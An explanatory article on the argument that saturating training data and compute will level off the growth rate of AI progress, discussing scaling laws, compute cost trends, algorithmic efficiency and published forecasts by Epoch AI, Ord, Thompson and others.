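# The growth-rate plateau argument: whether saturating data and compute limit further gains in AI

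## What the argument claims

The growth-rate plateau argument is that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) should stop speeding up, and may slow down, even if AI systems go on improving. These systems have improved mainly because developers trained them on more data with more computation. On this view, both inputs are now approaching limits, and the methods that might get around those limits use the same inputs. Researchers and executives have separately defended parts of the argument, but the full version is a reconstruction from their claims and has no known author.

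### Basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's performance. Language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. They first learn to predict a very large body of mostly human-made data, a stage called pre-training. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks such as mathematics problems and the training program adjusts the model's parameters according to a score for the result.

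Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP spent on training a model, and for the pre-training of a language model a common rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six comes from the way training works. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct the error. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text would thus need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Data and compute are therefore hard to treat as separate inputs. More data means more compute, and if the supply of data stops growing, additional pre-training compute can go only into a larger model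 or into repeated passes over the same text.

Inference compute is the compute used to run a model after training, roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token. The same hypothetical model would use about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If it wrote 99,000 tokens of reasoning first, it would use a hundred times as much in total.

### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Past gains in AI came mainly from more data and more compute.
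2. Data and compute are saturating: the supply is running out, its growth is slowing, or each addition brings less.
3. Learning to learn and creative generative models, which might have kept progress going, depend on the same two inputs.
4. Nothing else grows fast enough to compensate.

It follows, if all four are true, that the growth rate of AI progress levels off.

The argument depends heavily on the word "mainly" in premise 1. If better training methods produced half of the past gains, progress would continue at about half its past rate after data and compute stopped growing, provided that researchers can keep finding better methods without ever larger experiments.

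Premise 3 concerns two methods, meta-learning and creative generative models. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means training a system on many tasks so that it learns new tasks faster. A creative generative model produces text, images, programs or proofs that are both new and valuable. To support the argument, Premise 3 has to mean that these methods meet the limit at about the same point as ordinary training. Showing that they depend on data and compute is not enough, since all machine learning does. A method that needs a tenth of the examples still depends on examples, but it would postpone a shortage of them considerably.

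A numerical example illustrates premise 4. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold, effective compute grows tenfold. If training compute then grows only twofold a year, effective compute grows fivefold, and algorithmic efficiency would have to improve fivefold a year to restore the old pace. Premise 4 amounts to the prediction that no such acceleration will happen, in algorithms or anywhere else.

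One measurement already casts doubt on that prediction. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, tracked the cost of getting a fixed standard of performance from AI systems. On five tests of mathematics, science and game-playing, that cost has fallen by about 47% each quarter since 2023, which makes the same performance about thirteen times cheaper every year. Electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper that quickly. Cheaper chips also lower the cost, so the decline doesn't measure algorithmic efficiency alone, and a lower price for last year's performance doesn't guarantee a better model this year. Still, anyone who defends premise 4 has to explain why savings this large would not free resources for further progress.

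### Three senses of saturation

Premise 2 packs three different claims into one word, and evidence for one of them is often mistaken for evidence for another.

An input such as training text may run out. For example, if there were 100 trillion tokens of usable text and each generation of models used three times as much as the last, starting at 10 trillion, the third generation would use 90 trillion and the fourth would need 270 trillion, more than the entire stock.

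An input may also grow more slowly without running out. If growth in training compute slows from fourfold to twofold a year, compute still doubles every year.

Finally, each added unit of compute may bring a smaller gain. Suppose a model makes errors on 20% of questions, and every tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of the remaining errors. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 lowers the error rate to 18%, a gain of 2 percentage points for 9 extra units. Going from 10 units to 100 lowers it to 16.2%, a gain of 1.8 points for 90 extra units. The gain per extra unit falls by a factor of about eleven.

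Diminishing returns of this kind do not by themselves slow progress over time. A developer who can increase compute tenfold every year will remove a tenth of the remaining errors every year, for as long as the increases last. But progress then depends on continued exponential growth of the input, and slows if that growth slows. For the argument to work, premise 2 must therefore identify an input that runs out or grows more slowly.

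Parameter counts are a poor place to look for saturation. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says in its research chapter that reported counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years. But the leading laboratories have stopped reporting the figure, and training compute, which outsiders can estimate independently, has continued to rise. The plateau in reported counts may reflect who still publishes them more than how large the largest models are.

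### A plateau in level and a plateau in growth

The conclusion of the argument is ambiguous too. "Plateau" may refer to capability, that is, to how well AI systems perform, or to the rate at which capability grows. Three invented series of scores show the difference:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau in capability | 100 | 110 | 116 | 119 | 120 | 120 |
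| Plateau in growth rate | 100 | 105 | 115 | 130 | 145 | 160 |
| Continued acceleration | 100 | 105 | 115 | 130 | 150 | 175 |

In the first series, improvement stops. In the second, the yearly gain rises from 5 points to 10 to 15 and then stays there, so the systems keep improving at a steady pace. Only the second outcome, or one in which the yearly gain shrinks without reaching zero, is strictly a growth-rate plateau. The second and third series are identical up to year 3, so an observer in that year could not tell a coming plateau from continued acceleration.

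Whether growth has levelled off also depends on the scale, so the claim means little unless the scale is given. In the second series, growth measured in points is constant from year 3 onward, but growth measured in per cent falls from 13% in year 3 to about 10% in year 5.

The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates how the two kinds of plateau relate. Its author argues that AI will soon run into limits of compute, algorithms and data, among others, and that its growth will therefore be logistic, or S-shaped, as with bacteria that fill a petri dish. The standard equation for such growth is

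dC/dt = r × C × (1 − C/K)

where C is capability, r the initial growth rate and K the ceiling. The percentage growth rate falls from the very start. The absolute gain per year keeps rising until C reaches half of K, and only then declines. Progress on such a curve thus passes through a plateau in growth on its way to a plateau in level. One reader who replied to the essay accepted the S-shape but expected the curve to top out far above human ability, whereas the author placed the upper limit at roughly a very intelligent person with all of human knowledge at hand. They disagree about K, and the shape of the curve cannot settle that.

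### Who has held which premise

The first two premises have been argued for the longest, and their early defenders focused mostly on compute. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald, Lee and Manso argued that progress across many applications had relied heavily on more computing power and that continuing this way would become too expensive. Two years later, Lohn and Musser, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), forecast that the rapid growth of training compute could not last much longer. Neither group made the full argument, because both concluded that researchers would need more efficient methods, which leaves premise 4 open.

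By late 2024 attention had moved to data. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* reports that at an industry conference that November, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI said that pre-training on huge amounts of internet data had "genuinely hit a wall", but that progress in AI had not. Ali Ghodsi of the software company Databricks thought that cost alone made ever larger models impractical. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, disagreed and said that nothing he had seen led him to expect a slowdown. All three had commercial interests in the answer, and in Newcomer's account none of them presented measurements that would settle it.

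The best-known version of the data claim came a month later, in December 2024, when Ilya Sutskever told the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that the field had reached "peak data". Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and since left to start his own company. He argued that compute was still growing but data was not, because there is only one internet. This is premise 2 in the first of its three senses, applied only to data. Sutskever expected pre-training in its familiar form to end, but he did not infer that AI progress would level off. He pointed to machine-generated data, inference compute and more autonomous systems as possible successors.

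A more recent account, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) in the newsletter Second Thoughts, helps explain why the first two premises might both be true. It attributes the speed of the AI boom to resources that already existed when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and these chips suited the training of language models. Vast amounts of text were already digital. Developers could use these reserves far faster than anyone could have built them up. The essay estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. It predicts that some of these advantages will eventually fade, but describes the current pace of change as extreme. If the account is right, past growth is a poor guide to the long run, though the account does not show when the reserves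 will stop mattering.

Premises 3 and 4 have far fewer defenders. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* comes closest to combining them with the rest. The author assumes, without citing a source, that developers have already used 10% of all books and internet text. If performance rises by one fixed step each time the data is multiplied by a given factor, the remaining 90% would bring only a small improvement. If that factor is ten, the improvement would be exactly one step. The author also doubts that AI could generate the missing knowledge itself, because someone has to test new hypotheses in the real world and simulations contain only what people put into them.

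The essay compares better algorithms to sorting programs, which improved most between 1956 and 1959 and only slightly after that. In the replies, the author conceded that this was the weakest part of the case. Several readers had objected that people learn from far less data than language models do, so much better algorithms must be possible. One also cited an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms were improving by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold. Even this essay doesn't fully match the four premises. It has no premise about learning to learn, and it argues against an explosive, self-reinforcing takeoff, which one can reject while still expecting growth to accelerate for years.

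The most authoritative recent support for the first two premises comes from *AI Goes Mainstream*, the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which an expert panel assesses the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the twelve-person panel, and the report was published on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the panel's twelve main findings. The first is that the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years came from scaling, meaning the use of ever more compute and data, and that scaling is now running into constraints on both inputs, which is moving the frontier toward reasoning and inference compute.

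The panel attributes the data limit to a shortage of new, high-quality material, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). It attributes the compute limit to cost. According to the panel's figures in *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), from the news site Infobae, a leading model cost about $5 million to develop in 2021, while training one in 2026 costs close to $500 million. The two figures may not cover exactly the same expenses. If they are comparable, the cost grew about 2.5-fold a year, and another five years at that rate would bring the cost of a single model to $50 billion.

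A hundredfold increase in cost is a good reason to expect that spending cannot rise so steeply forever. It is weaker evidence that saturation has already begun, because costs would also rise this much if developers were still scaling up quickly and could find the money to do it. AI still depends on compute after the shift toward reasoning, since a model that reasons at length uses more compute to answer each question.

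Constantin reports that the panel expects further gains from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, all of which premise 4 rules out as sources of progress. The panel therefore does not draw the conclusion that the first two premises might suggest. In its twelfth finding, it describes the pace of the past five years as unprecedented and warns that, if the pace holds, the next five will be just as surprising. The panel has reason to be careful. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), which announces a talk by Wooldridge, lists among his topics why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling would go.

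By contrast, the same institute's yearly survey, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), lists as its first finding that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating. Part of its evidence is a coding benchmark on which scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% within a year. A test with a maximum score is poorly suited to showing whether progress is plateauing, since scores must level off near the maximum whatever happens to the models. The AI100 panel described pressure on inputs, while the AI Index describes a rise in performance. Both can be right if something other than data and pre-training compute is making up the difference.

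## Diminishing returns and what they imply for growth

Constraints on data and compute matter only to the extent that performance depends on them. Researchers describe this dependence with scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. In the best-known scaling law, returns diminish from the start.

### The scaling law and its constants

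A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error, called loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the actual token a probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their losses:

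L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The term A/N^a is the part of the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the part that comes from limited training data. Each term shrinks as its input grows. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data.

The other letters are fitted constants, and the first published values were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts and repeated the fit. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the software used to find the best constants in 2022 had stopped too early. Rounding in the published paper made the fit even worse.

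| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

The constants matter because developers use them to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised using a tenfold larger budget mostly to increase size, with a model 5.5 times as large trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and tokens should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times as large and had been trained with the same compute on far fewer tokens.

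The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both Chinchilla and their other two estimation methods. The corrected constants give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the original advice robust. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a ratio of 20 minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and that many developers train a smaller model on far more tokens because it is cheaper to run.

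### Two tenfold increases in compute

Suppose a developer starts with a model of Chinchilla's size and twice increases training compute tenfold, each time dividing the increase equally between parameters and tokens. The corrected constants predict the following:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
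| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |

The first increase lowers the loss by 0.053 and the second by 0.035, although the second adds ten times as much compute. Per added FLOP, the second increase lowers the loss by about one-fifteenth as much as the first. The older constants give different losses but show the same pattern, with reductions of 0.067 and 0.047.

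When parameters and tokens grow together, the loss above the floor is roughly proportional to C^(−0.18), where C is training compute. This power law has no point at which returns begin to diminish. Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor, whether the increase is from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP or from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. On a chart with ordinary axes, the curve appears to drop steeply and then flatten at a point that depends on the range plotted.

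Scaling has had diminishing returns all along, including in the years of fastest progress, so it is misleading to say that it has "reached" them.

If data runs short, returns diminish much faster than the power law for balanced growth suggests. If the developer in the example can't get more than 1.4 trillion tokens, the term B/D^b stays at 0.075, and no increase in parameters can bring the loss below 1.892. Using a hundred times the compute to add only parameters would give a predicted loss of 1.909, only slightly better than balanced growth gives with ten times the compute.

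### What the floor means and how far to trust the curve

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that remains because several words can sensibly follow the same opening. After "For breakfast she had", even a perfect reader of English cannot know whether "toast" or "eggs" comes next. At the corrected floor of 1.8172, an ideal model would typically assign the actual next token a probability of only about 16%.

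The floor limits how well any model can predict one particular body of text, not what an AI system can do. A different body of text would have a different floor, and people don't use these systems to get a low loss on web pages. Researchers infer the floor by extending a curve, and no one has observed it directly. The two estimates in the table of constants differ by 0.12, more than the total fall in loss from the two tenfold increases.

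Later work has also changed the formula. Because the original law simply adds the two terms, it assumes that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of training runs and found that the law errs by several per cent when a model has far too little or far too much data for its size. They proposed

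L(N, D) = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

in which the exponent k lets the two inputs interact. Growing both together then lowers the loss by more than the separate effects add up to. On their own runs, the average error of the most distant forecasts fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other set it barely moved, from 2.5% to 2.3%. Even an error of 2% is large here, since the part of the loss that the developer in the example can still remove is only 8% of the total. The calculation with a fixed supply of data is thus a rough guide. Diminishing returns survive the change of formula, however, because the new form also behaves like a power law when the inputs grow together.

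Long-range forecasts are less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for scaling-law constants that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the usual fit. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Better curve-fitting software would remove only some of this disagreement. In an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. The evidence from scaling laws is therefore much stronger for the general claim that returns diminish than for any exact estimate of the compute needed to reach a distant level of performance.

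### Thompson's calculation

In 2020, Thompson and colleagues warned that progress through more computing power would become too expensive. They tried to estimate how expensive before these problems with extrapolation were well known. Their theoretical argument starts from statistical theory, which implies that error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data. Neural networks work well when they have more parameters than examples, so the number of parameters must also grow fourfold. Training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least sixteen times the compute. If performance is defined as the inverse of error, compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

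They analysed 1,058 research papers and found that compute grew far faster in practice than this lower bound. On ImageNet, a test in which a program names the object in a photograph, compute grew as roughly the ninth power of performance, with a plausible range from the seventh to the fourteenth. At the ninth power, halving the error takes about 500 times the compute. Using the hardware that researchers reported, they estimated an exponent of around 50 for object detection and machine translation.

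Extending these trends gave enormous cost estimates. The best ImageNet error rate at the time was 11.5%, at a training cost of about $1 million. Reaching 5% would cost about $100 billion, and reaching 1% about 10²⁰ dollars, far more than the world's annual economic output. A second, less optimistic curve fitted the data about equally well and put the cost of reaching 5% at 10¹⁹ dollars. The gap between the two curves is an early example of the ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei later measured.

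Thompson and colleagues did not predict that anyone would pay these sums, and they based their cost estimates on the hardware available at the time. Hardware and algorithms have improved since, so the dollar amounts are out of date. The calculation still shows how quickly the cost of reducing error rises when methods do not improve.

Their broader warning, that limits on compute would soon constrain a range of applications, was less accurate about timing. If the AI100 panel's figures are comparable, the cost of a leading model instead rose about a hundredfold between 2021 and 2026, and developers paid it. Even so, $500 million is 1/200 of the $100 billion projected for a 5% error rate on ImageNet, and no one has yet tried a training run at that higher price.

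### How growth rates combine

Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining loss, so it makes sense to measure progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

On this scale, the contributions of training compute and algorithmic efficiency add, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold:

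5 × 3 = 15, or log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18 orders of magnitude a year

If compute growth then falls to 1.4-fold while algorithms improve as before:

1.4 × 3 = 4.2, or log₁₀ 4.2 ≈ 0.62 orders of magnitude a year

Progress on the logarithmic scale slows to about 53% of its old pace. Under the scaling law, the developer would remove about 23% of the remaining loss each year, down from 38%. Even if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would sustain about 40% of the old pace.

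These numbers are illustrative but not far from published estimates. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) cites fourfold for compute and threefold for algorithms, or twelvefold combined, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a cautious estimate of tenfold.

The calculation assumes that the two factors are independent, so that algorithms keep improving threefold a year however slowly compute grows. They may not be independent, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which experimental compute alone drives better algorithms. In that model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute, so if growth in experimental compute halves, growth in algorithmic efficiency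 eventually halves too.

In the example, compute growth falls from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year, or to about a fifth of its former rate on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, it drops from threefold to about 1.26-fold a year, and effective compute grows only 1.8-fold a year. Progress then runs at about a fifth of its old pace, compared with about half if algorithmic progress were independent of compute. How much a compute slowdown would reduce progress therefore depends largely on whether algorithms can keep improving without rapid growth in compute.

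Whitfill and colleagues state their assumption openly and note that it rules out runaway progress in which AI systems improve algorithms without more hardware. They applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, AI systems that can complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033, four years later than if compute kept growing at its past rate.

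### Why a small fall in loss can be worth a lot

Loss is easy to measure, but customers don't pay for lower loss itself. In the example, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the typical probability of the actual next token only from 13.9% to 15.2%. The practical value of this gain may be much greater than its size suggests, for two reasons.

A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in ability, partly because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with whether an answer is right. Suppose that one token in a hundred determines whether a piece of reasoning succeeds, and that a better model raises the probability of the correct choice at those points from 20% to 80%. The average loss falls by only 0.014, or less than 1%, yet the model now usually gets the crucial step right. The newsletter Interconnects similarly suggests that minor changes in loss could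 be disproportionately valuable.

The other reason is that long tasks multiply small errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple formula for this. If a model performs each step of a task correctly with probability p, it completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. The length of task at which it succeeds with probability s is therefore

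H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5%, the length rises to about 138 steps, and at 99.9% to about 690. The last improvement, of 0.4 percentage points, would hardly show on a test of single questions, but it lets the model complete tasks five times as long at the same success rate.

Each doubling of task length requires the error rate per step to halve, say from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%. If errors per step fall as a power law in compute, each halving takes the same multiple of compute, so exponential growth in compute yields exponential growth in task length. The same model can therefore show diminishing gains on short tests and accelerating gains on long tasks. But slower growth in compute would still slow the growth in task length.

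The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues used a deliberately easy task to test how real models behave. They gave each model a list of common words with a number attached to each, told it which words to look up, and asked it to keep a running total. The models had the knowledge and the plan, and only had to carry it out. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but larger models stayed correct for many more steps than smaller ones.

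Accuracy also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context included their earlier mistakes. Increasing model size did not fix this, but having models reason before answering did. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not perform even four steps at once, while its reasoning version, R1, performed over 100. GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, performed more than 2,100. So the simple formula is too optimistic for some models, and part of the gain in task length comes from inference compute, which the training scaling law leaves out.

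Loss is also an unreliable guide to particular abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. Loss tracks ability well if the training data stay the same, but developers keep changing their data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that post-training can raise performance considerably with no change in pre-training compute. The scaling law alone therefore cannot establish whether small reductions in loss will prove valuable.

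### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that AI scales badly despite its impressive progress. In an essay published by Forethought, he starts from the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he added that halving it again would take another millionfold increase. He says better algorithms reduce the compute needed but don't change how steeply it rises as loss falls.

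The figure of a million depends on how loss is measured. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so it implies that all loss can be removed. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, no amount of compute can halve the total loss from 1.974, while halving the part above the floor takes about 50 times the compute. Neither number measures how much more useful the model becomes. Ord's underlying point, that equal steps of progress require ever larger additions of compute, holds on either measure.

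Ord resolves the paradox by separating progress over time from progress per unit of resources. Progress over time has been fast because companies could multiply their spending from a low starting point. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before it. But progress per dollar has probably worsened on most measures. The spending could still be rational if financial returns rise faster than technical quality, or if AI systems become good enough to improve themselves before the money runs out.

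The main objection to a pessimistic reading is that exponentially rising costs are no obstacle if value grows as fast. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant, Ben West, pointed to OpenAI charts in which compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. West noted that a task twice as long would be worth only twice as much if one counted just the hours of human work it replaces, but he thought this too simple and asked for evidence of how value changes with capability.

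Ord doubted that the charts showed compute causing OpenAI's revenue to grow. If it did, revenue would have to rise almost exactly in proportion to compute, even as customers, competitors and training methods changed. He thought it more likely that growing revenue allowed OpenAI to buy more compute, and he didn't believe that ten times the compute in one year would have brought ten times the revenue. This is a good reason not to treat the charts as proof, but it doesn't show that the value of better models grows slowly.

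*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility of thresholds in inference compute, where returns diminish in a similar way. If a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, the thousandfold price might be well worth paying, however small the gain on an average test. The author does not claim to know whether such thresholds exist.

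Ord's forecast is milder than the figure of a million suggests. He regards compute scaling as the main driver of AI progress since 2020, and in the forum discussion he guessed that its contribution would become about half as important, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onward. He is neutral on whether the pre-training scaling laws will continue to hold, since scaling could become less useful in practice even if they do. He also thinks a new way to use compute might take over whenever an old one fades, so that a series of S-shaped curves adds up to a long upward trend.

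## Whether training compute is still growing

Diminishing returns slow AI down only if developers stop multiplying their inputs. Public data show fast growth in training compute up to mid-2025, but are sparse after that because the leading companies rarely publish the numbers outsiders need to estimate it.

### The largest known training runs

Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models and estimates how much compute went into training them. Five of its estimates trace the growth of the largest runs:

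| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

Training compute rose about 1,700-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 4.3-fold a year for just over five years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November, tracks the five largest models at each date and gives a slightly higher rate of fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, training compute doubles every 5.2 months.

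Analysts make such estimates in two main ways. If the developer has published the numbers of parameters and tokens, the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives the answer directly. Otherwise they work from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation:

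100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

An error in any factor causes a proportional error in the estimate. If utilisation was really 30%, the estimate is a third too high. Errors of that size hardly affect a trend that covers a thousandfold increase, but they make it uncertain whether Grok 3 or Grok 4 used more training compute.

In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, its training run was still the largest known to Epoch AI. If the largest run had grown fivefold over that year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth may have stopped, but it is at least as plausible that developers have kept larger runs secret. Epoch notes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has little data on closed models after early 2025, and there appears to be no public estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026.

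The indirect evidence is weak. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that the strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model might come from an unusually large increase in training compute, but he gives no figure. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. This finding is compatible with training compute growing at its old rate.

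### The forecast of 2022

People have predicted a slowdown in training compute before. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI found that the compute behind the largest models had been doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) estimated that if this trend continued at the prices of the time, the largest training run would cost more than the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion physics laboratory, by October 2022. By June 2026, it would cost more than the economic output of the United States. Even if the compute available per dollar doubled every two years, the second date would move only to May 2027.

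Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and "certainly well before 2026". It did break. The trend implied a training run of just over one million petaFLOPS-days, or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at the end of 2021. GPT-4, released more than a year later, used less than a quarter of that. By July 2025, the trend implied a training run about 900 times as large as Grok 4's.

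The slowdown was milder than this gap suggests, and it began before the forecast. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* dates the slowdown to around 2018 and estimates that frontier training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since then. Part of the earlier growth came from two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used enormous amounts of compute to simulate games of Go, but Epoch still finds a slowdown when it excludes them. Epoch also checked its growth rate against later models. Growth of fourfold to fivefold a year from GPT-3 would have put GPT-4 at 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Gemini Ultra at 4 to 8 × 10²⁵. The estimates of the compute actually used to train the two models fall within those ranges.

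Lohn and Musser also expected future progress to come far more from efficient algorithms and hardware than from massive increases in compute. This part of the forecast has held up less well, since the compute used in the largest known training run grew 25-fold between March 2023 and July 2025. CSET wrote in another report in December 2023 that growth in the largest runs "appears to be slowing", but the record rose tenfold over the next nineteen months.

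Growth in training compute has slowed from 11.5-fold to fivefold a year, which is saturation in the sense of slower growth. But most of that slowdown happened before ChatGPT existed, and AI progress didn't level off afterwards. The plateau argument therefore depends on a further, larger slowdown.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 looked like the start of a plateau in training compute. OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times more compute to train each whole-numbered GPT model than the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

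Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in where compute was most useful. Developers had typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, which is all later training, including reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason made post-training far more productive. By Epoch's rough estimate, a developer using these techniques could cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training achieves what previously took $200 million and $2 million.

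OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training at that scale needs many experiments and many suitable tasks, and both take longer to arrange for a bigger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding. On this account, OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result. Epoch inferred this from outside the company, but its account fits the spending figures. OpenAI's budget for research compute, which covers experiments as well as final training runs, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

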